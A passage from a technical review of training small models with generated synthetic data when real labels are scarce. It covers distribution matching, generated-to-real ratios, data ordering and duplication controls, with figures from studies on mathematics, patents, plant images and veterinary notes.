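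Ba and colleagues predict how one training step on each candidate solution would change the student model's loss on 512 labelled school mathematics problems. They shortlist the candidates predicted to help, then choose those that cover what the training data lacks. Only 65% of the candidates had verified answers, so wrong labels were common. With 128 selected solutions, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 87.3% of the test problems, against 85.2% when they selected for coverage alone. They used the 512 problems in addition to 2,048 real training examples, far more labelled data than most teams with scarce labels have.

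### SynAlign

In *Few-shot LLM Synthetic Data with Distribution Matching*, Ren, Du and colleagues (2025) match the inputs both before and after generation. Their method, SynAlign, first converts all the real texts to embeddings and gives each text an uncertainty of 1. It then picks the most uncertain text and its nearest neighbours as seeds, sets their uncertainty to zero and lowers that of similar texts. It repeats this until every text's uncertainty is below a threshold, so the seeds cover unusual texts as well as typical ones.

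For each group of seed examples, a language model summarises attributes such as the product, the reviewer's experience and the writing style, then writes new examples from the summary. SynAlign then weights the generated texts to minimise an approximation of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the generated and real texts, and draws the final training examples in proportion to these weights.

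Ren and colleagues added the selected texts to the full real training sets of three benchmarks. BERT's accuracy was:

| Training data | Film reviews | News topics | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 92.48 | 92.86 | 82.04 |
| With a random selection of generated texts | 92.86 | 94.29 | 82.04 |
| With all generated texts | 92.92 | 94.60 | 83.74 |
| With a matched selection | 93.30 | 94.75 | 83.81 |

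Selecting generated examples to match the real data beat selecting them at random on all three benchmarks, but was barely better than using all of them. Compared with using all of them, matching classified about seven more of the 1,800 test film reviews correctly, and about one more of the 1,200 Amazon reviews. With the smaller DistilBERT as the student, using all the generated Amazon reviews was slightly better than matching.

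The results also show that closeness to the real data isn't enough. By Wasserstein distance, news texts from a simple prompt were closer to the real ones than SynAlign's matched texts were (0.047 versus 0.052), and so were Amazon reviews (0.093 versus 0.107). But students trained with the simple prompt's texts scored about a point lower on both than students trained with SynAlign's.

In a week-long trial in an app store's search advertising, adding generated queries matched to real ones to the training data raised a revenue measure by 2.86%. The control model was trained only on real queries, so the trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from the matching.

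None of these experiments tested matching when labels are scarce. The smallest real set had 13,800 examples, and SynAlign chose seeds from the whole set and matched the generated examples to all of it.

### Averages and spread

SynAlign's approximation of MMD compares the generated and real sets only through linear projections of their embeddings, so it matches only their averages. Rezaei, Kovacevic and colleagues (2025), in *High-dimensional Analysis of Synthetic Data Selection*, suggest that the average may matter less than the spread. Generated requests could all be three words longer than real ones but vary in length just as much, which changes only the average, or they could all be exactly eight words long, which removes the spread. The covariance describes this spread, including which features vary together.

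For linear models with many features, Rezaei and colleagues prove that when the student trains on a mixture of real and generated data, a difference in covariance between the two sets affects its error on real data, while a difference in averages does not. The averages affect at most two directions among hundreds, and the real examples correct for them. When the student trains on generated data alone, averages matter too. The proof assumes that both sets follow the same labelling rule and that the real set isn't too small compared with the generated one. The second assumption may not hold for a team with ten examples per label.

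In one experiment, an image classifier fine-tuned on 200 real CIFAR-10 images per class reached 63.4% accuracy. Adding 800 of 10,000 generated images per class raised accuracy to 67.7% when the images were chosen at random, 67.0% when they were those closest to the real average, and 69.2% when they were chosen to match the real covariance. Real images in place of the generated ones would have given 74.4%.

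Images close to the average tend to resemble one another, so choosing them reduces variety. The pool for this test came from generators whose variety the team had deliberately limited, which favours a method that restores it. With a pool from ordinary text-to-image models, matching the covariance was only 0.2 points better than choosing images near the average.

### Counting canola branches

The clearest evidence on label shares comes from plant images. Darvishpour, Cieslak and Runions (2026), in *The Effects of Synthetic Data and Label Distribution on Canola Branch Counting*, trained a small image model, ResNet-18, to count the branches on canola plants. They split 788 real images of plants with 1 to 40 branches into 400 for training, 100 for validation and 288 for testing. The generated images came from a simulation of plant growth, so the exact branch count in each was known. The score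 is the average error in branches over five runs.

With real images alone, the error was 1.069. The team tried thirty ratios, from 0 to 29 generated images per real one, without adjusting the label shares that the simulation produced. Most ratios between 1:1 and about 22:1 beat real data alone, with clear gains from 5:1 upwards. The best was 7:1, with an error of 0.988, but ratios up to 18:1 were nearly as good. Above about 22:1, the error was higher than with real images alone.

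The team then fixed the number of generated images at 18,000, or 45 per real image, and changed only the share of images with each branch count. It started with equal shares and moved towards those in the real data in ten steps. In a separate test, it smoothed the real shares by spreading each one over neighbouring counts.

| Generated images per real one | Label shares | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.069 |
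| 7 | From the simulation | 0.988 |
| 45 | Equal | 1.700 |
| 45 | 90% of the way to real | 0.927 |
| 45 | Real | 0.942 and 0.955 |
| 45 | Real, smoothed | 0.912 |
| 90 | 90% of the way to real | 1.211 |

Generating equal numbers of images for each branch count made the model much worse than using no generated images, because it filled the training set with branch counts that rarely occur. When the mix of branch counts was close to that of the real data, 45 generated images per real one did better than the best ratio in the first experiment. The wrong mix may therefore have caused much of the harm at high ratios in that experiment, but not all of it, since doubling the ratio to 90 still raised the error sharply.

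The benefit of stopping slightly short of the real shares is less certain. The team tested the real shares twice, once in each experiment, and the errors differed by 0.013, almost as much as the gap between 0.927 and 0.942. The evidence for smoothing is stronger, because the error fell steadily from 0.955 to 0.912 and was nearly flat over the wider half of the smoothing range. Darvishpour and colleagues suggest that smoothing helps by adding examples of rare counts. But adding too many raised the error, to 0.993 with a minimum of 10 generated images per branch count and to 1.109 with a minimum of 100.

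These results look better than they would in practice, because the team calculated the real label shares from all 788 images, including the 288 in the test set. Normally, a team would have to estimate the shares from its training labels, which would be less accurate. Smoothing might then help more, because it also evens out chance gaps in a small sample.

### What a few dozen real examples can reveal

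A few dozen real examples can show that generated requests are much too long or too polite, but they are poor evidence of finer differences. If 3 of 30 real messages are complaints, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 2% to 27%, so the right weight for the company's generated complaints could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.53. Even if the true share is 10%, a random sample of 30 has a 4% chance of containing no complaints, and the weight estimated from it would be zero.

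Detailed matching is harder still. Rezaei and colleagues calculate covariance in 32 dimensions, which involves 528 separate numbers. They did report a gain with only 30 real microscope images, from 86.8% with no generated images to 90.0% with matched ones. But randomly selected generated images gave 87.3%, another selection method gave 89.7%, and results typically varied by about two points between runs.

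One safeguard is to correct only part of the way. The company could count its even split as ten real messages, five of them complaints. With 3 complaints in 30, the estimated share becomes 8/40, or 20%, and the weight is 0.4. With no complaints in 30, the weight is 0.25 instead of zero.

Matching the inputs requires no labels, so a company with thousands of old unlabelled messages can use them all as the target and save its labelled ones for checking the rule. The Welsh team chose to use ten seeds per intent, so the seed counts don't reflect how often users make each request. Usage logs would give a better estimate, even if a rough classifier had to sort them.

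A larger sample doesn't help if it is unrepresentative. Suppose the company found its labelled messages by searching for angry words, and 70% of them are complaints. Matching would then raise the weight of generated complaints to 1.4, when the correct weight is 0.2. The student would do worse on ordinary messages than with no matching, but if the test messages came from the same search, its test score would probably still improve.

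The labelling rule is easier to check directly. A person who knows the real rule can label fifty generated requests without seeing the generator's labels. If ten of the person's labels differ from the generator's, about a fifth of the labels in the generated set are probably wrong, and the mismatches show which intents the prompt needs to define better.

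## How many examples to generate, and how to mix them in

Once the generated requests look right, the Welsh team has to decide how many to make. It can keep prompting with the same ten seeds per intent, or add something new, such as more real requests, related documents or a stronger generator. Both enlarge the training set, but repeated prompting from the same material yields less and less that is new. In Welsh and Azerbaijani, Anikina and colleagues saw scores level off at five to six generated sentences per seed.

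### More from the same source

Guo and colleagues measured how quickly a fixed source runs out. They took 1,833 mathematics and 2,010 physics questions from SuperGPQA, a collection of graduate-level questions, and had a large model answer each one until it had 32 correct answers. They then trained students on the first 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 answers to each question. Accuracy was still rising at the top of the range with one generator and had nearly stopped with the other:

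| Generator and student | Maths, 16 answers | Maths, 32 | Physics, 16 | Physics, 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen2-7B | 39.8 | 42.4 | 28.5 | 30.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama-3.1-8B | 36.7 | 38.6 | 31.1 | 32.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen2-7B | 32.9 | 33.8 | 25.6 | 26.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-8B | 34.1 | 34.0 | 26.9 | 26.7 |

With Qwen2.5-72B as the teacher, the gains from generating more answers had nearly stopped at 16 to 32 answers per question, even though its students still scored far below its own 46.6% in mathematics. With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the teacher, doubling the answers from 16 to 32 still added about two points.

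To explain the slowdown, Guo and colleagues assume that each answer shows the student some of the techniques it needs, and that many techniques are rare. If a technique appears in one answer in ten, the chance that 32 answers all lack it is 3%. If it appears in one in a hundred, the chance is 72%. With a long tail of rare techniques, accuracy after r answers per question is roughly

P(r) = P∞ − A × r^(−α),

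where P∞ is the ceiling for that set of questions and that generator, and A and α are fitted constants. Each doubling of r closes the same fraction of the remaining gap. If α is 0.5, for example, that fraction is 29%.

The team fitted the curve to the results for up to 16 answers and used it to predict the result for 32. Across the eight combinations of subject, generator and student, the average error was 0.45 percentage points. A straight line on a logarithmic scale did nearly as well, with an error of 0.54, and a straight line has no ceiling, so the results don't show precisely where the ceiling lies. They suggest that a team can train on a few small sets and predict fairly well whether doubling its synthetic data is worth the money. Part of the rise may come from longer training, because every student made the same number of passes through its data, so larger sets meant more steps.

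Comparisons between sets of equal size avoid that problem. The team compared answering all the questions with answering half of them twice as many times, or a quarter of them four times as many. In physics, using all the questions was best at every size. In mathematics, it made little difference in small sets but was best in large ones. The difference was larger with a broader mix of science and engineering questions. Adding more answers to a pool of 80,000 or 160,000 questions barely helped, while adding new questions with one answer each kept raising the score steeply.

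Changing how the generator answered the old questions had little effect. The team tried lower temperatures, different personas, selecting for variety and repairing mistakes. In mathematics, the average effects of these and similar changes ranged from a loss of one point to a gain of 0.35. In physics, dropping the correctness check raised the share of wrong answers from 3% to 43% but didn't lower the score. Dropping it also let in difficult questions that the check had excluded for lack of correct answers, which may have made up for the errors. When the team kept the set of questions fixed, dropping the check lowered the score by half a point.

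### Fifty radiology sentences

A small source with less reliable labels can run out much sooner. In the low-resource test of *RadAnnotate*, Shetty and colleagues started from 50 real "reports", apparently single sentences, that mention an uncertain finding. In this test, unlike the main one, the generator had access only to these 50. The team added between 12 and 75 generated sentences and trained five students on each mixture:

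| Generated sentences | Per real sentence | F1 | Standard deviation over five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.03 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| 25 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.03 |
| 37 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| 62 | 1.25 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| 75 | 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.04 |

The rise to 0.71 is much larger than the variation between runs, but the differences between scores with 37 or more added sentences are not. The test set for this category has only 41 sentences, and the standard deviations don't include the uncertainty from such a small test set. The results therefore support adding between 37 and 75 sentences, with no clear best number.

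When Shetty and colleagues added about 30% generated sentences to their full set of real data, F1 fell from 0.93 to 0.91 for anatomy, from 0.85 to 0.81 for definite findings and from 0.95 to 0.92 for absent findings. Only uncertain findings, which had 309 real sentences, improved slightly. The likely cause is missing labels, which teach the student model to overlook terms it should find. In a rough check of the generated sentences against a list of common terms, between 23% and 53% of the matching terms were unlabelled, depending on the category.

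### New answers, rephrasings or new questions

A team that can't find new seeds can still choose what to generate from the ones it has. *Balancing Cost and Effectiveness of Synthetic Data Generation Strategies for LLMs*, a 2024 Scale AI study by Chan, Pu and colleagues, compared new answers to the seed questions, rephrased questions and entirely new questions. Llama 3.1 70B generated the data used to fine-tune Llama 2 7B on school mathematics, SQL database queries and school science. The seed questions came without answers, so the generator supplied every label.

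| Task | Strategy | 100 seeds, 1,000 examples | 100 seeds, 10,000 | 100 seeds, 100,000 | All seeds, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | New answers | 25.9 | 32.8 | 32.1 | 65.8 |
| | Rephrased questions | 27.5 | 37.7 | 41.7 | 67.6 |
| | New questions | 26.8 | 40.3 | 53.5 | 68.2 |
| SQL | New answers | 38.5 | 49.3 | 40.7 | 72.3 |
| | Rephrased questions | 40.3 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 70.9 |
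| | New questions | 38.1 | 65.7 | 71.2 | 74.1 |
| Science | New answers | 61.5 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 76.1 |
| | Rephrased questions | 61.4 | 64.4 | 61.9 | 76.5 |
| | New questions | 62.5 | 68.3 | 73.1 | 78.3 |

With 100 seeds and 1,000 generated examples, it hardly matters whether you generate new questions or new answers to existing ones. With 100 seeds and 100,000 examples, training on new questions scores 12 to 30 points higher than training on new answers, and the new answers have started to make the student model worse at SQL. With all 3,000 to 7,500 seeds, the strategies score within about three points of one another.

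A new question takes more calls than a new answer, because the generator has to write the question and then answer it. Chan and colleagues counted two calls for a new or rephrased question and one for a new answer, and found that new answers work best when few calls are available. With 100 seeds, it becomes better to switch to new questions at 27 to 51 calls per seed. The average switching point is about 18 calls per seed with 1,000 seeds and 16 with the full sets. These points are approximate because they come from fitted curves that cannot fall, although some of the measured scores did.

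Rephrasing usually came second at large budgets, but it works well when the generator is weak. When Llama 2 7B wrote the questions for the mathematics task, its entirely new questions lowered the student's accuracy by about 15%, while its rephrased questions worked almost as well as those from larger models.

Here too, adding seeds helped more than generating more questions. On all three tasks, a student trained on 25,000 new questions based on 1,000 seeds outperformed one trained on 100,000 based on 100 seeds, although the lead in SQL was only 0.3 points.

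Guo and colleagues got the opposite result. They used DeepSeek-V3.1 to write about four new questions from each seed question, and in training sets of equal size these did worse than additional answers to the seed questions. One possible reason is that the new questions had less reliable labels, since they came only with DeepSeek's own answers, whereas answers to the seed questions could be checked against known ones. Graduate-level questions are also harder to write well than school-level ones. A team has more reason to generate new questions if its model rarely makes mistakes on the task.

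### Shuffled together or one after the other

The student can train on real and generated examples shuffled together, or on the generated ones first and the real ones last. Kim, Griggs and colleagues (2021) used the two-stage order in *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills*, before prompted generation became common. Their students judged how similar two passages of American legislation were, on a scale from unrelated to identical. They made synthetic pairs by swapping words, substituting synonyms and splicing in pieces of other bills. RoBERTa scored 76.8 on macro F1 when trained on 3,305 human-labelled pairs alone, and 79.9 when trained on 10,000 synthetic pairs before the human-labelled ones. Larger synthetic sets brought no further gain. Kim and colleagues didn't try shuffling, so the result doesn't show whether the order mattered.

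Wachter, Niehaus and Schöning (2025), in *Development of Hybrid Artificial Intelligence Training on Real and Synthetic Data*, compared training in sequence with shuffling on image classifiers trained from scratch. They kept the training set the same size and varied the synthetic share from 10% to 90%, using three datasets and three types of network. Averaged over ten runs, training in sequence did better in 69 of 81 settings, and its lead generally grew with the synthetic share. At 90%, it made one network about twice as accurate on small photographs as shuffling did. Extra training can't explain this, because both methods allowed 100 passes and each sequential pass covered only part of the data. The clearest exception was a convolutional network with black-and-white drawings as its synthetic data and real photographs as its target, which consistently did better with shuffling.

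The order can also change how much generated data is useful. In Che, Phan and Lam (2026), in *R&D*, the student outlines objects in photographs, and diffusion models produce altered versions of each real image that keep its outlines as labels. The score is the overlap between predicted and true outlines, divided by their combined area and averaged over the classes:

| Generated per real image | 209 real, shuffled | 209 real, in sequence | 1,464 real, shuffled | 1,464 real, in sequence |
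|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.2 | – | 81.8 | – |
| 2 | 78.5 | 80.2 | 82.9 | 84.0 |
| 4 | 79.2 | 81.5 | 82.0 | 85.3 |
| 6 | 76.9 | 82.2 | 80.1 | 87.1 |

When real and synthetic images were shuffled together, the score peaked and then fell, and with 1,464 real images it ended below the score for real images alone. When the model trained on the two sets in sequence, with the real images last, the score kept rising. This fits Li and Zou's analysis, in which a final stage on real data removes the floor that a shuffled mixture leaves.

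Some of the difference may come from the amount of training. Che and colleagues report runs of 30,000 steps but don't specify whether the sequential students got that many in each stage. If the length was fixed, shuffling also meant that students trained on each real image fewer times. A student with 1,464 real images would train on each one about 330 times if it used no others, but about 47 times if they were shuffled with six generated images for each real one.

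The evidence for text is weaker. *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* found at most small effects from training on generated patents first, and its results favoured shuffling them with the real ones. With only ten real examples per label, a long final stage on real data could bring back the overfitting that the generated examples were meant to prevent. A team should test both approaches and watch the score on real validation data during the final stage so it can stop early.

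### Why no single ratio works

*Few-Shot Synthetic Accented Speech for ASR Fine-Tuning* (2026) illustrates why the ratio of generated to real examples means little without the number of real ones. The study added 500 generated utterances to a handful of real recordings. With three recordings of Indian English, the generated speech cut the error rate from 19.5% to 16.8%. With about eight or more, models trained on real speech alone did better. The generated speech therefore helped at a ratio of 167:1 but did harm at about 63:1.

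Across studies, the best ratios range from zero to more than 70:

| Task | Real examples | Best generated-to-real ratio | Other ratios tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian-accented speech (*Few-Shot Synthetic Accented Speech for ASR Fine-Tuning*) | 3 to 7 | 71 to 167 beat none | Only a fixed set of 500 |
| Uncertain radiology findings (Shetty and colleagues) | 50 | 0.75 to 1.5 | None higher |
| Other radiology labels (Shetty and colleagues) | 552 to 2,033 | 0 | 0.3 was worse |
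| Patent topics (*When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?*) | 165 | About 2 to 4 | Real data alone was worse |
| Canola branches (Darvishpour and colleagues) | 400 | 7 | Nearly as good up to 18 |
| Object outlines, shuffled (Che and colleagues) | 209 | 4 | 6 was worse |
| Object outlines, shuffled (Che and colleagues) | 1,464 | 2 | 4 and 6 were worse |
| Object outlines, in sequence (Che and colleagues) | 209 and 1,464 | 6 | None higher |
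| Legislation, in sequence (Kim and colleagues) | 3,305 | 3 | Level up to 30 |
| Brain scans (Shidani and colleagues) | About 4,500 slices | About 2 | 8 was worse |

The shop's ratings show how two of the causes interact. The best ratio of synthetic to real ratings fell from 1.7 with 20 real ratings to less than 0.1 with 200. If a better generator halves the bias, the best number of synthetic ratings rises from 13 to 67 with 200 real ratings, and no longer has an upper limit with 20.

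The table broadly fits this pattern. Within one method, shuffled object outlines, the best ratio falls from 4 to 2 as real images increase, although the two sets of images also differ. Generator quality could explain why 50 radiology sentences supported so few generated ones, which had missing labels, and why 400 canola images supported many more, since the simulation counts the plants' branches exactly. The kind of synthetic data matters even when the generator is the same. In pretraining, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* found that the best share of synthetic data was about 30% for rephrased web text but often under 5% for textbook-style text in smaller runs.

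Several entries also depend on what the researchers tried. Some of the best ratios are just the highest ones tested, and the canola team got a better result at 45:1 after correcting the label shares. A ratio from another study is therefore useful only as a starting point.

Collecting a few more real examples may help more than tuning the ratio of synthetic to real data. *Real Data Closes Synthetic-to-Real Gap in Optical Chemical Structure Recognition* (2026) trained models to read diagrams of molecules, replacing rendered images with real ones while keeping the total at about 496,000. Raising the share of real images from 0% to 5% gave roughly two-thirds of the improvement gained by raising it to 70%. But 5% is still about 25,000 images, far more than a team with scarce labels has.

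### Choosing a ratio on a small validation set

A team can choose its own ratio as follows:

1. Set aside real examples for validation and testing before generating anything, and never use them as seeds.
2. Generate and filter one large set, then take subsets with 1, 2, 4 and 8 generated examples per real one. Each subset should contain the smaller ones, so that the scores differ less by chance.
3. Train at least three students at each ratio, including zero, with the same number of training steps.
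4. Choose the smallest ratio whose average validation score is within one standard error of the best.
5. At that ratio, compare shuffling with training on the generated examples first.
6. Measure the chosen student once on the test examples.

If the score is still rising at 8, the team can double the ratio again. The runs usually take little compute with a small student model. Kim and colleagues trained on 10,000 synthetic pairs in about 40 minutes on four older graphics cards.

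A small validation set makes it hard to tell which ratio is best. Suppose it has 100 examples, and two students differ on ten of them, with one right and the other wrong. The difference between their scores then has a standard error of about three points, which is too large to detect a true lead of two points reliably. For a two-point lead to be twice its standard error, the set would need about 1,000 examples. Picking the highest score also tends to overstate how good the winner is. If five ratios were equally good and each pair of students differed on ten of the 100 examples, the winner's score would be about 2.6 points too high on average. The final test in step 6 corrects for this.

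Repeated runs reduce the noise that comes from the random start of training and the choice of real examples. With three recordings of Indian English, the standard deviation of the error rate between runs was 3.1 points on real speech alone and 0.5 with generated speech added, so a single run of each could easily have shown no benefit from the generated speech, or twice the true benefit.

Even a larger validation set can mislead. Kim and colleagues had 472 validation pairs and averaged five runs. For LEGAL-BERT, a model pretrained on legal text, 5,000 and 10,000 synthetic pairs tied for the best validation score, while 50,000 gave the best test score. Choosing the amount by validation score would have lowered the test score by at most 0.3 points, because scores are so similar across that range. But the gain from using synthetic data at all was only 0.3 points on the validation set, compared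 with nearly two on the test set. A team relying on the validation result might have abandoned a useful method.

Ten real examples per intent may be too few to set any aside for validation. The team can instead split them into five parts and train five times, holding out a different part for validation each time. For each run, it has to generate a new synthetic set from only the four training parts, since otherwise the generator would have seen the validation examples. With the Welsh assistant's ten intents, the five runs give 100 validation results in total, so differences of two or three points between ratios would still mean little.

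## Whether the gain comes from the text or from extra training

Researchers usually fix the number of passes through the training set, so a student given generated examples also trains for longer, as in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues and by Guo and colleagues. A student with very few real examples may be undertrained, in which case more update steps would help regardless of the text.

The smallest training set in *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* has 165 real patents. In batches of 16, one pass takes 11 steps, so the limit of 10 passes allows about 110 steps. Adding generated texts increases the set to about 22,600, and a single pass then takes over 1,400 steps. The student with generated text therefore takes more training steps in its first pass than the student with only real patents takes in all its passes.

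Two controls can separate the effect of the synthetic text from the effect of extra training. A duplication control repeats the real examples until the training set is as large as the mix of real and synthetic examples. Equal-step training gives every student model the same number of updates, regardless of its training set.

### 165 patents, repeated

The patents describe assistive technology, such as hearing aids and wheelchairs, and each can have several of 64 labels. The team trained students on 165, 781, 1,409 or 9,566 real patents. In the smallest set, 58 of the labels have only two or three examples. Six open generators with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, wrote new texts for given labels or paraphrased the real patents. In a seventh configuration, the team gave one of them, Qwen3-4B, more varied seeds. The main score is micro F1, which pools the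 decisions for all labels, so common labels count most.

These are the best results for BERT-for-Patents, a small model pretrained on patents:

| Real patents | Real only | With generated text | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 165 | 0.120 | 0.702 | 0.582 |
| 781 | 0.239 | 0.763 | 0.524 |
| 1,409 | 0.637 | 0.793 | 0.156 |
| 9,566 | 0.876 | 0.883 | 0.007 |

Undertraining could explain why generated text seems most valuable when labels are scarce, since a student with 9,566 real patents already gets up to 6,000 steps. With 781 real patents, five runs with different random seeds scored 0.000, 0.018, 0.115, 0.529 and 0.532, so some students had apparently learned almost nothing when training stopped.

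The team then repeated the 165 real patents until the set was as large as the one with generated text. BERT-for-Patents scored 0.678 when trained on the copies alone. Repetition therefore accounts for 0.558 of the 0.582 gain, and the generated text adds only 0.024.

Even a gain of 0.024 may overstate the benefit, because 0.702 is the best of seven configurations. The seven averaged 0.673, and four scored below the copies. But on macro F1, which gives rare labels the same weight as common ones, all seven scored between 0.435 and 0.475, compared with 0.423 for the copies. The generated text therefore probably did help with rare labels.

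The team also tried cheaper ways of enlarging the set, and a second student, ModernBERT, which is not specialised in patents:

| Training set | Texts | BERT-for-Patents | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 165 real patents | 165 | 0.120 | 0.314 |
| With back-translations | 330 | 0.182 | 0.371 |
| With random word edits | 825 | 0.354 | 0.392 |
| With 100 rephrasings of each by Qwen3-4B | 16,633 | 0.673 | 0.505 |
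| Real patents repeated | 22,630 | 0.678 | 0.354 |
| With new generated texts (best generator) | About 22,630 | 0.702 | 0.622 |

For BERT-for-Patents, the score rises with the number of texts, almost regardless of where they come from. For ModernBERT, repetition adds only 0.040, while new texts add 0.308. The same generated texts can therefore help one student model a lot and another hardly at all, once both have had enough training.

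The ModernBERT comparison has two weaknesses. Each real patent appears about 137 times in each pass through the repeated set, so if the team checked for overfitting only after each full pass, the student may have overfitted before training could stop. ModernBERT's scores also depended on the numerical precision of the training run. On a second computer system, the score for real patents alone was 0.091 instead of 0.314 until the team switched to higher precision.

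The study's comparison with focal loss has the original confound. Focal loss is a training objective that gives more weight to hard examples, and the team reports that generated text beat it by 0.219. But the student trained with focal loss had only the 165 patents, so it was also limited to about 110 training steps.

### Paraphrases and mixtures

The team's first set of paraphrases contained about 400 texts, roughly three per patent after filtering. BERT-for-Patents scored 0.000 with these added, whichever generator produced them. The team attributes this to the lack of variety in 165 source patents, but exact copies add no variety and scored 0.678. Too little training is a more likely cause, especially since 100 paraphrases per patent gave 0.673. However, too little training doesn't explain why the score fell from 0.136 to zero as the team added more of the 400 paraphrases.

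In a further experiment, the team kept the size of the training set fixed and varied the share of generated text:

| Training set | BERT-for-Patents | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Real patents only, repeated | 0.678 | 0.354 |
| 70–80% generated | 0.704 | 0.519 |
| Generated only | 0.290 | 0.183 |

Training on a mixture beat training on either source alone, so the generated text improved results beyond what repetition did. By this comparison, it added 0.026 for BERT-for-Patents and 0.165 for ModernBERT.

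These results are hard to reconcile with the main ones. The main training set was more than 99% generated, yet ModernBERT scored 0.622 on it, well above the best mixture here. The settings probably differed in a way the paper doesn't explain. Because the 0.165 difference comes from within a single experiment, it is a safer estimate for ModernBERT than the 0.268 difference between the best main result and the copies.

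### Did the label names give the answers away?

The prompts named the labels, and between 79% and 91% of the generated texts mention at least one label name, compared with 50% of the 165 real patents. A student could therefore score well by looking for those names. The team ran four checks with BERT-for-Patents:

- Replacing label names with a neutral marker in the training and test texts lowered the score from 0.702 to 0.654.
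- Removing label names from the prompts and generating the texts again lowered it from 0.693 to 0.593.
- Leaving out the six broadest labels, such as "hearing", preserved 96% to 97% of the gain in macro F1.
- The labels whose names the generators overused most were not the ones that improved most.

The team concludes that label names don't explain most of the gain. That holds for the raw gain from 0.120, but most of that gain comes from extra training. In the second check, which left label names out of the prompts, generated text gave 0.593, below the 0.678 from the duplication control, which repeated the real patents. For ModernBERT, the same check gave 0.417 at higher precision, somewhat above the 0.354 from repetition.

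The filters for overlap with the test set seem adequate. The team removed near-duplicates and patents from the same family as a test patent, and no remaining generated text had a similarity above 0.88 to any test patent.

### Distance from real patents, and harm to search

The number of texts also helps to explain why generated sets that differed more from the real patents gave larger gains when real data was scarcest. With 165 real patents, the correlation between the gain and maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of that difference, was +0.95. It was −0.50 with 781 patents, −0.73 with 1,409, and close to zero with 9,566.

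At the smallest size, the newly written sets were far from the real patents but had about 25,000 texts each. The paraphrased sets were closer but had only about 410, so distance mostly reflected the size of the set. Once the paraphrased sets were large enough to train on, closeness to the real patents started to help. Volume may not fully explain why the more distant sets scored higher, since the same tendency appeared among the newly written sets, which were similar in size.

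The texts that improved classification made search worse. The team added them to a collection of real patents and measured how well the first ten search results matched the query, using nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1. The score fell from 0.525 to 0.360 with new texts and to 0.396 with paraphrases. Some of the drop occurred because a larger collection contains more wrong answers, but the score still fell to 0.451 when new texts replaced real ones, keeping the collection the same size.

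Only one of the four prompt types asked for text in the style of a patent. With only those texts, the score still dropped by about 30%. The team counted a result as relevant if its labels overlapped with the query's, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen in a professional search for earlier inventions. It does suggest that a classifier can learn from texts that don't otherwise resemble the real ones.

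The team repeated the classification experiment on scientific abstracts with 336 labels. Generated text raised ModernBERT's score from 0.309 to 0.496 with 652 real abstracts, and from 0.473 to 0.514 with 1,630. The gain was smaller with more real data, but the experiment had no duplication control, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the text.

### Veterinary notes at equal steps

Brundage (2026), in *Synthetic Data for Veterinary EHR De-identification*, compared augmentation, substitution and equal-step training on one task. The student model had to find names, clinics, places, dates and other identifiers in veterinary notes so that a hospital could remove them before sharing the notes. The main measure was the share of notes in which the model missed at least one identifier, because even one missed name makes a note unsafe to release.

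Brundage trained PetBERT, a model pretrained on British veterinary notes, on 1,249 real notes and tested it on 3,750 others. To generate a synthetic note, a program hid the identifiers in a real one, and a language model wrote a similar note with placeholders for names and dates. The program then filled in invented details and recorded their positions, so the labels were exact. Brundage lists ChatGPT and Gemini 3 Pro as the paper's AI tools.

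The figures are the percentage of test notes with a missed identifier:

| Comparison | Real only | 50% generated | About 90% generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, three runs | 6.32 | – | 4.02 |
| Augmentation, five runs | 3.81 | 3.55 | 3.49 |
| Equal training, 4,000 steps | 3.50 | 3.43 | 3.44 |
| Substitution, same number of notes | 3.64 | 4.16 | 5.34 |

In the first comparison, the training set grew from 1,249 to 11,631 notes, which raised the number of steps from about 630 to 5,800. When every student trained for 4,000 steps, the largest difference between them was 0.07 percentage points, or about three test notes. That is well within the variation between runs, so generated notes had no clear safety advantage.

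Training longer on the real notes alone raised F1 from 0.830 to 0.886, close to the 0.890 that PetBERT reached with 90% generated notes in the five-run augmentation test. With the same number of training steps, F1 was 0.895 when half the notes were generated and 0.865 when 90% were, so a moderate share of generated notes may have raised F1 slightly and a large share lowered it.

The drop from 6.32% to 4.02% is doubtful in any case. When Brundage repeated the experiment with five runs, the figure for real notes alone was 3.81%, and generated notes lowered it by only 0.32 points. The baseline therefore differed by 2.51 points between the two experiments, more than the 2.30-point drop in the first. The paper attributes this difference to different training regimes, but it describes both experiments as fixing the number of passes, and F1 for real notes alone was almost the same in both.

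Replacing more of the real notes with synthetic ones made the student model less safe at every step. When only 5% of its training notes were real, it missed an identifier in 5.45% of test notes (about 204), compared with 137 notes when it was trained on real notes alone. F1 fell only from 0.847 to 0.820, so a team that didn't count the notes with missed identifiers could easily find the result acceptable.

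The generated notes differed from the real ones in several ways:

| Property | Real training notes | Generated notes |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 57 words | 36 words |
| Notes with identifiers that name no person | 23.8% | 0% |
| Notes with identifiers that repeat one | 15.5% | 0% |
| Places, as a share of identifiers | 4.9% | 0.8% |
| Dates and times, as a share of identifiers | 18.4% | 7.5% |

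The generated notes were short even though the prompt specified a length within 30% of the original. They never repeated an identifier because each placeholder could appear only once. A student model trained mostly on these notes trains on few examples where a date is the only identifier. Brundage suggests that such mismatches explain the missed identifiers, but didn't test this by correcting the mismatches and retraining.

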